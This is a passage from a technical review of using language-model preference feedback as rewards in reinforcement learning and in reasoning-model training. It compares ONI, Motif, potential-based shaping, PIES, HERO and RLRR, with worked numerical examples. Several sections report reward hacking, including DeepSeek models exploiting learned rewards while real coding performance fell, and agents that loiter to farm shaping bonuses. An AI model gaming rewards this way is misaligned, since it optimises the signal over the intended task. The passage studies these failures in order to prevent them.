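Motif needs a varied set of recorded games before training starts. Such records may not exist if an agent can't learn from the true reward. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that removes this requirement. While the agent plays, a language model on another computer labels some of the new messages, and ONI updates the learned reward.

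The language model was Llama 3.1 8B, much smaller than Motif's labeller. It could label only about one observation in 2,500, or roughly 810,000 messages in a training run of two billion steps. The agent kept playing while the model labelled messages, starting with the most recent.

Zheng and colleagues tested three ways of turning the model's judgements into a reward:

- *Lookup*: the model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the program stores the answers in a table. Helpful messages pay 1, and all others, including those without a label, pay 0.
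- *Classification*: a neural network learns to predict the same labels, so it can also judge new messages.
- *Ranking*: the model compares pairs of messages and the program fits a score to its choices, as in Motif.

All three methods used the division by N³. Averaged over five runs, classification matched Motif on the score task and on the third- and fourth-level tasks. It did somewhat worse on the oracle task, but Zheng and colleagues kept that task's known loophole, so the success rates don't show how often agents found the real oracle. Lookup was nearly as good as classification, and ranking did not significantly improve on classification.

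This is surprising, because a ranking can express more than a yes-or-no label. A few gold pieces and a hoard of several hundred are both "helpful", but only a ranking can give the hoard a higher reward. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this made little difference because their agents saw only the early part of the game, where a small set of messages recurs. Simple labels also take less computation. ONI's agents saw about 70,000 different messages, which would need 70,000 labels but form about 2.4 billion possible pairs.

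The comparison put ranking at some disadvantage. The prompt for helpful and unhelpful labels included four worked examples, and the ranking prompt had none. The ranking network also had more to learn, because it received the game state as well as the message. The result shows that simple labels can be good enough on these tasks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of judgement are equally informative.

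Ranking also depended on which pairs the model compared. When the researchers removed duplicate messages before choosing pairs, the agent failed to learn. They suspect this left too few comparisons involving common messages, such as the blank one that most screens show. With 70,000 different messages, the blank one would appear in only about one pair in 35,000. When duplicates were kept, the messages the agent saw most often also appeared in the most comparisons.

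Two further tests raise doubts about how much a strong language model contributes. In the Motif experiments, larger versions of Llama 2 had led to higher success rates, but when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, the 8B and 70B versions produced similar results on the score and oracle tasks. They also tried a much simpler reward that used no language model and measured how similar the words in a message were to the words in a description of the goal. This reward performed almost as well as Motif and ONI, but it failed completely on all three tasks where they tested it without the reduction for repeated messages.

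The word-similarity reward failed when the goal required understanding whole sentences. The researchers asked one agent to collect gold but not kill monsters, and another to kill monsters but not collect gold. With word similarity, the two agents behaved almost identically, because both descriptions contain nearly the same words. With ONI, one concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

### Comparisons against scores, code and similarity

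*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways to get a reward from a language model, including pairwise comparison. It tested them on NetHack, the word game Wordle, difficult web tasks and simulated robot-arm tasks. The agents received no true reward during training, and the results are averages over ten runs.

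| Method | What the model provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | A choice between two observations | The only method that worked in all four domains |
| Direct scores | A number from 0 to 5 | Nearly as good on the web tasks, much worse on NetHack |
| Code | A program that calculates the reward | Depended on what information the program could use |
| Similarity | A measure of how closely an observation matches a description of the goal | The weakest overall |

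The low result for similarity seems to conflict with ONI's result, in which word similarity did well. The two studies measured similarity differently, and the reduction in reward for repeated messages may explain part of the gap, since ONI's version failed without it.

Reward code did badly when the model writing it had little information. For the robot tasks, GPT-4o wrote rewards based on camera images. Agents trained on these rewards never succeeded unless GPT-4o had also seen an expert demonstration, and then they succeeded 79% of the time. The comparisons needed no demonstration and came from a smaller model, but on one robot task they led to only 15% success until the researchers trained the labelling model further on captioned images from that task.

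Klissarov and colleagues also checked whether the comparison-based rewards resembled value estimates, as the Motif results had suggested. They compared each learned reward with the values that an agent learned at different stages of training. The learned rewards matched these values more closely as the agent improved, and more closely than they matched the environment's own reward. In Wordle, they wrote a nearly optimal player and calculated its values directly, and the learned reward matched those values almost perfectly. In a small grid world where the agent had to pick up a key and open a door, the learned reward was high at both steps. The agent learned the task in a fraction of the time it needed when rewarded only at the goal.

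They then tried removing the division by N³, because counting repeats is difficult when no two observations are exactly alike. They showed the language model short sequences of NetHack messages instead of single ones, and told it to avoid highly repetitive sequences. This worked about as well as counting, but only if the model labelled the agent's new experience during training. Performance collapsed with labels collected in advance, and was just as poor when the reward depended only on the current message. Motif used labels of that kind successfully, so much of its success depended on the division by N³.

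### Newer results and rival methods

Later work supports comparisons over direct scores. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a review of methods for learning reusable skills, argues that a language model's direct output may reliably detect success but often can't accurately rank a state against the alternatives. *LILO* (2025) found the same advantage outside reinforcement learning, in a program that searches for the option a user would like best and uses a language model to estimate how much the user would like each one. Estimates based on pairwise comparisons were more reliable than scores the model gave directly, and led to better choices.

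Comparisons still fail when the labeller can't work out what happened. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) asked language models to compare paths through a simple grid, where the better path was the one that spent more steps on the goal square. Open Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did poorly because they miscounted those steps. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short program to count them, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. But a designer who can count the steps with a program could calculate the reward the same way, without a language model.

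The main alternative to asking a language model for comparisons is still to have it write the reward as code. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model writes a shaping reward, the agent trains on it briefly, and automatic checks test for signs of failure. The model then revises the code, up to three times. The designer can read and correct this code, unlike a neural network fitted to comparisons. But the code needs information that a program can process, so this approach suits a grid world better than text messages or camera images.

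Another approach is to have the language model play the game, but Klissarov and colleagues found in 2023 that such an agent made no progress in NetHack. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) later trained language agents on NetHack with the game score as the reward. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), Dai, Gopnik and colleagues used a language model to build a symbolic description of how the environment works. Their agent used this description to plan, and it transferred what it had learned to new tasks better than Motif did.

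Asking for pairwise preferences therefore has a clear advantage over asking for a numerical score, but not over asking whether a message is helpful, at least in early NetHack. The NetHack tests comparing these methods used language models from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model might give better scores or write better code. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) tests a richer judgement than pairwise preference by asking models that can interpret images to rank several options at once.

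## Adding the learned reward without changing the task

Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif's agents on a weighted sum of two rewards, and the best policy for such a sum may not be the best policy for the true reward. Whether a designer can rule out this mismatch depends on how the agent uses the learned reward. A task with a single decision is enough to show the differences between these uses.

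Suppose an agent stands beside the goal. Entering the goal gives a true reward of 1 and ends the episode, waiting gives 0, and γ = 0.9. A network fitted to comparisons gives the state beside the goal a score of 0.3, which is sensible because the agent has nearly arrived.

If the designer adds this score to the reward for every step that leaves the agent in that state, waiting forever earns 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. Finishing earns only 1, so the optimal policy is to wait, even though all the labels were correct. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns of the same fault in shaping code written by language models, where a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs. On a small grid with lava, adding code that a model wrote in one attempt lowered the average success rate from 64% to 38%, though results varied widely between seeds.

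Multiplying the learned reward by a smaller weight w can remove the fault. Waiting then earns 3w, so finishing is better whenever w is below one third. But this limit applies only to this state and this discount factor. With γ = 0.99, waiting earns 30w and the limit falls to one thirtieth. If the agent could collect the same 0.3 per step ten steps from the goal, the limit with γ = 0.9 would be about 0.13, ignoring any learned reward on the way. The designer needs a weight below the limit in every state, and finding the state with the lowest limit may be as hard as solving the task.

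Using the same score as a potential avoids this harm. Each wait gives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.03, so waiting forever earns a discounted total of −0.3. Finishing earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Finishing is better by exactly 1, as it was under the true reward, because shaping subtracts 0.3 from both options.

| Use of the learned reward | In the example | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
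| Replaces the true reward | The agent waits, unless the learned reward for finishing is above 3 | The same optimal policies only under strict conditions, such as ranking every trajectory correctly in a deterministic task | Labelling mistakes become part of the task |
| Weighted sum | The agent waits if w is above one third | The same optimal policies only if the weight is small enough for the task | The safe weight is unknown, and a very small one gives little guidance |
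| Potential | The agent finishes | The same optimal policies for any scores, if the potential follows the rules below | Poor scores can slow learning, and good ones can't add an aim that the true reward omits |
| Exploration only | The agent may wait at first, but learns that finishing is better | The learned reward never enters the policy's objective | Poor scores waste steps, and the algorithm has to learn from behaviour that its own policy didn't choose |

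A potential is the natural choice when the true reward is correct and the agent only needs help learning from it, but not when the comparisons are meant to correct that reward.

The potential form also works for bonuses that don't come from comparisons. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converted intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for novelty, into potentials. In two grid worlds, this stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training.

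### Rules for a learned potential

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017) shows why in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, using an example where an agent chooses between two endings. One gives a true reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with potential 0 and γ is 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent prefers the worse ending. This happens because no later step cancels the last potential when the shaped rewards are summed over an episode, and the agent's actions determine which potential comes last.

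This rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. Suppose the agent in the waiting example runs out of time after waiting for ten steps. With a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to −0.3. If the program leaves the final potential at 0.3, they add up to about −0.2, so the agent gains about 0.1 by being in a high-scoring state when time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

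Potentials should also stay below the reward for reaching the goal. Müller and Kudenko derived this rule in 2025 from the first updates that a Q-learning agent makes. If the potential beside the goal were 1.5 instead of 0.3, finishing would give 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while a single wait would give −0.15. Finishing would still be optimal, because waiting forever adds up to −1.5. But if the agent's estimates started at zero, its first updates would lower the estimate for finishing more than the estimate for waiting, and it would avoid the goal for a while. With a goal reward of 1, no other rewards and initial estimates of zero, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1, so the designer has to rescale the Bradley–Terry scores to this range.

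A learned potential changes whenever the program refits it to new labels. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the program uses each state's potential at the time of the agent's visit. The program then adds that potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when the agent leaves. They tested this in a maze with a shortest route of 41 steps, drawing a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered a state. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, but took longer than agents without shaping.

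Algorithms such as SAC complicate this because they reuse stored experience. Suppose state B had a potential of 0.6 when the program stored a step from A to B, and 0.2 when it stored a later step from B back to A, while A's potential was 0 both times. Ignoring discounting, the stored shaping rewards are 0.6 and −0.2, so each trip around the loop gives a total of 0.4. The program can prevent this by recalculating all stored shaping rewards after each refit. Bahrpeyma lists stored experience and reward normalization among the features of modern systems that make the theoretical guarantees conditional. How quickly a reward can change without making learning unstable remains an open question.

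### Can the agent "learn away" a potential?

Memarian and colleagues chose not to use potential-based shaping in SORS, arguing that a potential only sets the agent's initial value estimates, so its effects can be "learned away" over time.

The argument rests on a proof in Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003). In the waiting example, one Q-learning agent starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping rewards. A second agent receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts with the potentials filled in. If both finish from the state beside the goal, the first compares a reward of 1 − 0.3 with an estimate of 0, and the second compares a reward of 1 with an estimate of 0.3, so the error is 0.7 for both agents. If they wait instead, the error is −0.03 for both.

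Wiewiora shows by induction that this equivalence holds as long as the two agents have the same experiences. A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess that experience gradually overwrites.

The guidance does fade with a fixed potential and a table, but that isn't necessarily a fault. The agent needs guidance most before its first success. Until then, repeated visits without reward lower the estimates for familiar states, which pushes the agent towards promising states it has visited less. Fading becomes a problem if it happens before the agent reaches the goal.

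The equivalence also fails for most learned potentials. Devlin and Kudenko prove that no initial table can reproduce the effect of a potential that changes during training, because nobody knows the later changes when filling in the table. A neural network also has no separate entries to fill in. Müller and Kudenko point out that its estimates for unvisited states can change at any time during training, so a good initial estimate may disappear before the agent can use it.

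The objection may be stronger for the delayed rewards in Memarian and colleagues' tests of SORS. Replacing the true reward removed the lump sums that arrived every 20 steps, whereas a potential would have left them in the training reward. The experiments didn't include a potential, so we can't tell how much worse it would have been.

### The same optimal policy, learned slowly

Even an ideal potential can fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal values as potentials in a 25-by-25 grid world. Agents whose value estimates started at 0 quickly learned good routes, but those that started at −1 or 1 didn't converge within 100,000 steps. With this potential, a correct move gives a reward of exactly 0 and a wrong move slightly less. If the estimates start at 1, every move turns out worse than estimated, so the agent keeps trying the alternatives. If they start at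 −1, a wrong move can turn out better than estimated, and the agent repeats it.

Shifting all the non-terminal potentials by a constant can correct for the initial estimates and for a constant reward at each step, but it can also reward the agent for ending the episode anywhere. In a version of the grid with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the recommended shift for estimates starting at 0 is −20. End states must keep a potential of zero, so the agent gains up to about 20 wherever the episode ends. Some runs learned the route very quickly, while others got stuck going back to a place where the time limit had ended an earlier episode.

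Low potentials also have a drawback. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are below the optimal values, the number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If the estimates are too high and outcomes are certain, it grows only polynomially.

### A potential from small vision models

Müller and Kudenko built their 2026 method, VLM-PBRS, around these rules. It uses a vision-language model to compare images of a simulated robot arm:

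1. The robot acts for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the program stores camera images.
2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images. The model receives each pair with a short goal description, such as "Open a drawer", and picks the image that is closer to the goal, or neither.
3. The program fits a score to these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. A sigmoid function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the program multiplies the result by 0.9 to keep the potential below the goal reward of 1.
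4. The program recalculates the stored shaping rewards, and the robot continues training with SAC.

A run of a million steps uses about 5,000 labels. In tests on four tasks, 10 labels per batch worked about as well as 20 or 40, but 5 did worse.

Four of the seven tasks came from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects. The labeller was Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for Meta-World and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for the kitchen. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position, and episodes continued until a time limit.

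To check the labels, Müller and Kudenko took 100 images per task from expert runs and asked for a comparison of every pair in both orders. They counted the image with the object closer to its goal position as better. If the object was equally close in both, they counted the image with the gripper closer to the object as better. Always choosing the second image would score 49.5%.

| Task | Correct labels | Chose the second image | Effect of the potential, compared with the true reward alone |
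|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59% | 81% | Much faster, and faster than a hand-designed dense reward |
| Open a window | 55% | 94% | Faster |
| Open a drawer | 48% | 93% | Slightly better |
| Open a door | 49% | 89% | Slightly better |
| Open a microwave | 75% | 40% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | 41% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | 56% | Faster |

These results are averages over five runs. With the true reward alone, some runs reached the goal by chance and then learned quickly, while many others earned nothing, so the baseline depends heavily on luck. More accurate labels didn't always lead to faster learning. The kitchen labels were the most accurate, but learning there was slower and less reliable because the robot is harder to control.

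Ovis2's preference for the second image did less damage than it might seem, because the program draws pairs in random order. An automatic choice of the second image therefore favours each image about half the time, and these labels largely cancel out. The remaining labels can be informative. On the window task, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times in 10,000. If it never chose the first image in both orders of the same pair, there were about 1,280 pairs for which it would choose the same image in either order, since that image would come first only about half the time. To reach 54.7% accuracy overall, it must have been right on about nine in ten of these pairs. The same calculation for the drawer task gives only about one in three, so the remaining labels there were mostly wrong.

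Müller and Kudenko also added the same kind of learned reward directly to the true reward. This worked about as well as the potential on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. They also indicate that it performed worse than the true reward alone when the labels were no better than chance.

They blame bad incentives from wrong labels, but slow learning may also contribute. Their settings list a sigmoid output for both methods, which would limit the directly added reward to between 0 and 1 per step. The goal position would then give at least 1 per step and every other position less than 1, so the best policy would usually still be to reach the goal and stay there. But a robot that already collects 0.8 per step beside the handle has less to gain from exploring further.

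### When every label is wrong

To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced Ovis2 on the door task with a rule that used the true distances and flipped a chosen share of its labels. They ran each setting 20 times. Learning was generally faster with more accurate labels, and they report gains in sample efficiency at 60% accuracy and above. Even with every label wrong, the agents finished with better performance than those trained on the true reward alone.

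Their description of early training is inconsistent. They write that agents with mostly wrong labels tended to start out worse than the true-reward agents, but also that all the shaped agents outperformed the true-reward agents. Both statements can be true only if the second refers to later training.

Labels that are all wrong encourage the robot to avoid the goal, so they can't have helped by guiding it there. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the potential made exploration more efficient in another way. One possibility is that any positive potential penalizes the agent for staying where it is. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.45, each step without movement gives 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45, or about −0.0045. If the agent's estimates start near zero, familiar states will soon look worse than unfamiliar ones, whatever the labels were. A constant positive potential would test this explanation, because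 it includes the penalty but no information about the task.

Random shaping has helped exploration before. Devlin and Kudenko tested random potentials on a game in which two agents have to coordinate to earn the highest reward. The agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time without shaping, and more often with random potentials, even when the potentials favoured a bad outcome.

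The difference may also come from memory size rather than the potential. In the listed settings, the shaped agents have a memory of 200,000 steps and the true-reward agents have a memory of 1,000,000, which could affect how quickly they learn from a rare success.

An improvement over training on the true reward alone is therefore weak evidence that the labels were useful. Learning in this experiment was faster with accurate labels than with inaccurate ones, which is better evidence. The small gain on the drawer task, where the labels were no better than chance, may have come entirely from exploration.

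Müller and Kudenko also acknowledge that wrong labels could make learning slower than with the original reward, as the random potentials did in Devlin and Kudenko's maze.

### Rewarding changes in a noisy score

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, also reward an agent for changes in a learned score, but they leave out the true reward. A language model compares consecutive states, the program fits a score σ to its choices, and the agent receives

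reward = σ(current state) − σ(previous state).

The guarantee for potentials doesn't apply without the true reward. If we ignore discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to the last score minus the first, so the agent's task is to end in a high-scoring state. If the network gives the highest score to the wrong room, the agent learns to go there. Setting the final score to zero wouldn't help, because every policy would then earn the same total.

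The advantage of this method is that the reward for moving between two states is smaller when the language model is less certain which is better. The program can ask the model about the same pair several times. If the model chooses each state five times out of ten, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, and moving between the states gives a reward of 0. If it chooses one state six times out of ten, the best-fitting gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. At nine out of ten, the gap is about 2.2. If the agent received the scores themselves as rewards, two equally good states could both give it a large reward at every step.

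Lin and colleagues tested this on three grid worlds, with zero, one or two locked doors, and three robot-control tasks. In the grids with doors, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 ranked between 89% and 99% of pairs correctly, and score differences generally led to faster learning than direct scores. Llama 3 8B and Mixtral ranked only 54% to 65% correctly, and with one query per pair, agents didn't learn these tasks with either method. Asking Mixtral five times per pair and using score differences gave the best results on all four tasks where they tried it.

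They then simulated a labeller that was right only 60% of the time in the grid with two doors. With one query per pair, the average return was about 0, but with ten it was almost optimal. This is plausible if the mistakes are independent, because the majority of ten answers is right about 79% of the time when there is no tie. But a real model can give the same wrong answer ten times. Ovis2's bias towards the second image, for example, would persist however often the query was repeated, unless the program also swapped the images.

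Direct scores did better than score differences on Hopper, a one-legged robot, when the labels came from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B. The prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in consecutive states, and Lin and colleagues suspect that these weaker models encouraged the robot to speed up instead of just moving forward. With both kinds of reward, the agents needed a penalty for each step or a similar correction to avoid reward hacking. In the grid with one door, score differences worked with a wide range of penalties, many of which prevented agents with direct scores from learning.

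### Fading out the learned reward

A designer can also use a strong learned reward early in training and then reduce its weight to zero. The agent then trains on the true reward, but it may still have estimates it formed earlier. In the waiting example, an agent trained with a weight of 1 learns that waiting is worth 3. After the weight reaches zero, each further wait lowers this estimate by only 1% if the learning rate is 0.1. The agent needs about 110 more waits before the estimate falls below 1 and finishing looks better.

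Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, avoid this problem with a method called policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, one learned only from the true reward and the other only from the advice, which can be any reward function. It picks the action with the highest value of

true-reward estimate + ξ × advice estimate,

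where ξ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Once ξ is 0, only the estimates from the true reward affect the agent's choices.

In the waiting example, the advice makes waiting worth 3 and finishing worth 0. Under the true reward, finishing is worth 1, and waiting one step before finishing is worth 0.9. The agent therefore waits while 0.9 + 3ξ is greater than 1, until the weight ξ falls below about 0.03. After that it finishes, if it has tried finishing often enough to know its value. The weight has to fall almost to zero because, under the true reward, finishing now is worth only slightly more than finishing one step later.

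Behboudian and colleagues designed PIES after finding a flaw in an earlier method that turned arbitrary advice into a potential. That potential depended on the action as well as the state, so it didn't cancel out when the agent compared actions, and bad advice could lead to a suboptimal policy. They derived a correction that fixed this, but in their tests good advice then no longer sped up learning. With PIES, good advice sped up learning both in a 20-by-20 grid world and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. When the advice was misleading, the agent still reached the optimal policy.

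The designer has to choose how quickly ξ falls before knowing how good the advice is. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that a fixed schedule can waste steps on bad advice and drop good advice too early. It proposes replacing the schedule with a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and learns from the results which to choose. This suits a designer with a true reward, because the returns show whether following the advice helps.

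## Adding preference scores to automatic checks when training language models

When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems, a program can compare its final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, the program can run the model's code on tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The approach has since become a standard way to train models to reason.

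Each answer is an episode, and the result of the automatic check is a sparse true reward. An answer with a long calculation that is correct until an error in the last line gets 0, the same as nonsense. A network fitted to preferences between answers, known in language model training as a reward model, could score the first answer higher.

### Four answers with the same mark

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, this algorithm samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage:

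advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero. Implementations then set all four advantages to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards contribute nothing to the update in this case, which leaves at most a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. The same happens when all four answers are right.

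Now suppose a reward model scores the four wrong answers 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the program adds these scores to the marks.

| Answer | Mark | Advantage from marks alone | Preference score | Advantage with scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right method, slip in the last line | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Right set-up, wrong formula later | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Wrong set-up | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

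The language model now learns to write more answers like the first and fewer like the last.

Groups like this are common. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that if a model solves a question 10% of the time, all eight answers will get the same mark in 43% of groups of eight. By the same formula, the figure is 66% for groups of four and 19% for groups of sixteen. Easy questions cause the same problem later in training. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, trained a model on problems of medium difficulty and found that the share of questions with mixed marks fell from about 60% to about 40%.

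### Adding the scores directly

In 2024, *Tulu 3* tested the simplest combination, adding a reward model's scores to the automatic check, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. Runs that used only the check did better on GSM8K across six strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The combined reward also gave noisier results on a wider set of tests.

This result provides little evidence about GRPO, because the experiment used PPO. PPO learns an estimate of how well the model will do on each question, so it can learn from a group of identical marks. If the estimate is 0.3 and all four answers get 0, each answer has done worse than estimated. PPO therefore didn't need the preference scores to break ties. The reward model had also learned from general chatbot preferences, which may be a poor guide to mathematics.

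In the same experiments, PPO reached its highest GSM8K scores when its value estimates started from a copy of the reward model. The preferences then provide initial estimates that later results from the automatic checks can revise, much as a fixed potential provides initial values in Q-learning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use preference scores for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that models came to exploit learned rewards during large-scale training, and that retraining those rewards to keep up takes a lot of computation. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek relied on automatic checks, with small additions for format and for keeping to one language.

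DeepSeek did use preferences for general requests, where no automatic check exists. Its reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. Another DeepSeek model compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order to offset any bias towards one position, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use risked reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

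### Keeping the scores inside bands

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced HERO, a method that lets preference scores separate answers with the same mark but never lets a wrong answer outscore a right one. The program divides each group into answers that passed the check and answers that failed. It then rescales the scores within each part:

- failed: reward = −α + 2α × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)
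- passed: reward = 1 − β + 2β × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

With α = β = 0.05, the setting for problems that are easy to check, failed answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passed answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A direct sum doesn't limit rewards this way. If the pass/fail mark (0 or 1) and an unscaled preference score each have a weight of 0.5, a wrong answer with a score of 6 gets a reward of 3, while a right answer with a score of 2 gets 1.5.

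HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the preference scores vary widely. Tao and colleagues write this weight as a multiplier on the reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel any multiplier shared by the whole group. So the weight can only have an effect if the program applies it to the advantages or leaves out the division.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check reliably. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, specializes in mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of test problems solved.

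| Training reward | Four test sets that are easy to check | Two test sets that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Preference scores only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Automatic check only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Direct mixing did no better than the check alone. With three weights, it scored 55.9% to 58.7% on the easy-to-check sets. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder sets, it scored 60.2% to 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the check alone and 73.2% for HERO. This agrees with *Tulu 3*, which used a different algorithm and reward model.

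The bands account for most of HERO's gain on the easy-to-check sets. Without the extra weighting of questions, HERO still reached 60.8%. Replacing the reward model with one about ten times larger raised the average only from 62.0% to 62.8%. With a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO's gain over the check was smaller (40.1% against 37.6%). On HardVerify-Math, HERO with this model did worse than the check (28.4% against 31.6%).

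Tao and colleagues also measured how well the reward model ranks answers. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the chance that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one averaged 79%, with a median of 92%. This is reassuring about the reward model in general, but the check already separates right answers from wrong ones. HERO requires the reward model to rank wrong answers against each other, which this measurement doesn't test.

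### When every answer in the group is wrong

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the narrow bands keep the reward model's influence small. For example, two right answers with rewards of 1.05 and 0.95 and two wrong ones with rewards of 0.05 and −0.05 get advantages of 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, close to the 1 and −1 that the marks alone would give.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the standard GRPO formula removes the effect of the band's width. The four answers in the earlier table would get rewards of 0.05, 0.017, −0.017 and −0.05. Dividing by their small standard deviation produces the same advantages as before, from 1.34 to −1.34. A band a hundred times narrower would give the same result. For these questions, the reward model alone determines what the language model learns, and the best wrong answer is reinforced more strongly than a right answer in the mixed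 group.

*CoRPO* (2025) criticizes GRPO for reinforcing wrong answers when the rewards are graded. A wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average, which is common early in training and on hard questions. This probably helps when the method is correct and the answer has only a slip at the end, but reinforcing a confident, well-presented mistake teaches the model to repeat it.

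Niu and colleagues limit this effect in their method, RLRR. A ranking model reads several answers together and puts them in order, and the program adds a small bonus to each mark:

reward = mark + 0.1 × tanh(number of ranks / rank − 1).

In a group of four, the bonuses are about 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0. The program always ranks right answers above wrong ones, and it favours shorter right answers over much longer ones. It then caps the advantage of a wrong answer at 0.001 and keeps that of a right answer at −0.001 or higher. For the four wrong answers in the table, the cap would cut 1.34 and 0.45 to 0.001 and leave the two negative advantages unchanged. The language model learns which wrong answers to avoid most, but training barely reinforces the others.

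With a model of 8 billion parameters, RLRR raised the average on eight mathematics tests from plain GRPO's 62.9% to 65.9%, and the average on two kinds of logic puzzle from 54.3% to 64.8%. But DAPO, a related algorithm that discards groups with identical marks, reached 64.2% and 63.3% without any preference scores. Most of the gain on the logic puzzles therefore did not require a ranking model.

In another control experiment, Niu and colleagues tested the ranking itself by keeping right answers above wrong ones but randomly ordering answers with the same mark. Average scores on four mathematics tests were 36.3% for GRPO, 37.5% for the random order and 38.0% for the learned ranking. About 70% of the improvement over GRPO therefore required no information about which answers people or models would prefer.

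They credit the random version's gain to the rule that right answers outrank wrong ones. That can't be the full explanation, because GRPO already rewards right answers more. The cap on advantages could also explain the gain, if the random version kept it. With the cap, a random order pushes some answers down and hardly any up when the whole group is wrong, and does the opposite when the whole group is right. The language model therefore learns that wrong answers are bad and right answers are good even when all the marks in a group are the same, information that plain GRPO doesn't use. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) uses the same information more directly, by penalizing wrong answers according to the model's confidence in them, and reports improvements with both Llama and Qwen models.

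Larger groups also reduced the need for a ranking. With eight answers per question, RLRR led GRPO by 55.3% to 54.3%. With sixteen, both reached 55.4%, presumably because fewer groups had answers that all received the same mark. But the lead was only 0.4 points with four answers, where ties should be most common. Differences this small could easily change from one training run to another.

The 2026 results support one of HERO's design choices, the rule that right answers must outrank wrong ones. When Niu and colleagues removed this rule, the average score on six mathematics tests fell from 47.1% to 45.7%.

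### Errors in the automatic check

A simple checking program will reject a correct answer that lists the solutions in a different order or writes a formula in an equivalent form. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 answers to problems that are difficult to mark. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, while a stricter one accepted only 10.1% of the right answers. With a low threshold, the AceMath reward model accepted 91.7% of the right answers, but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

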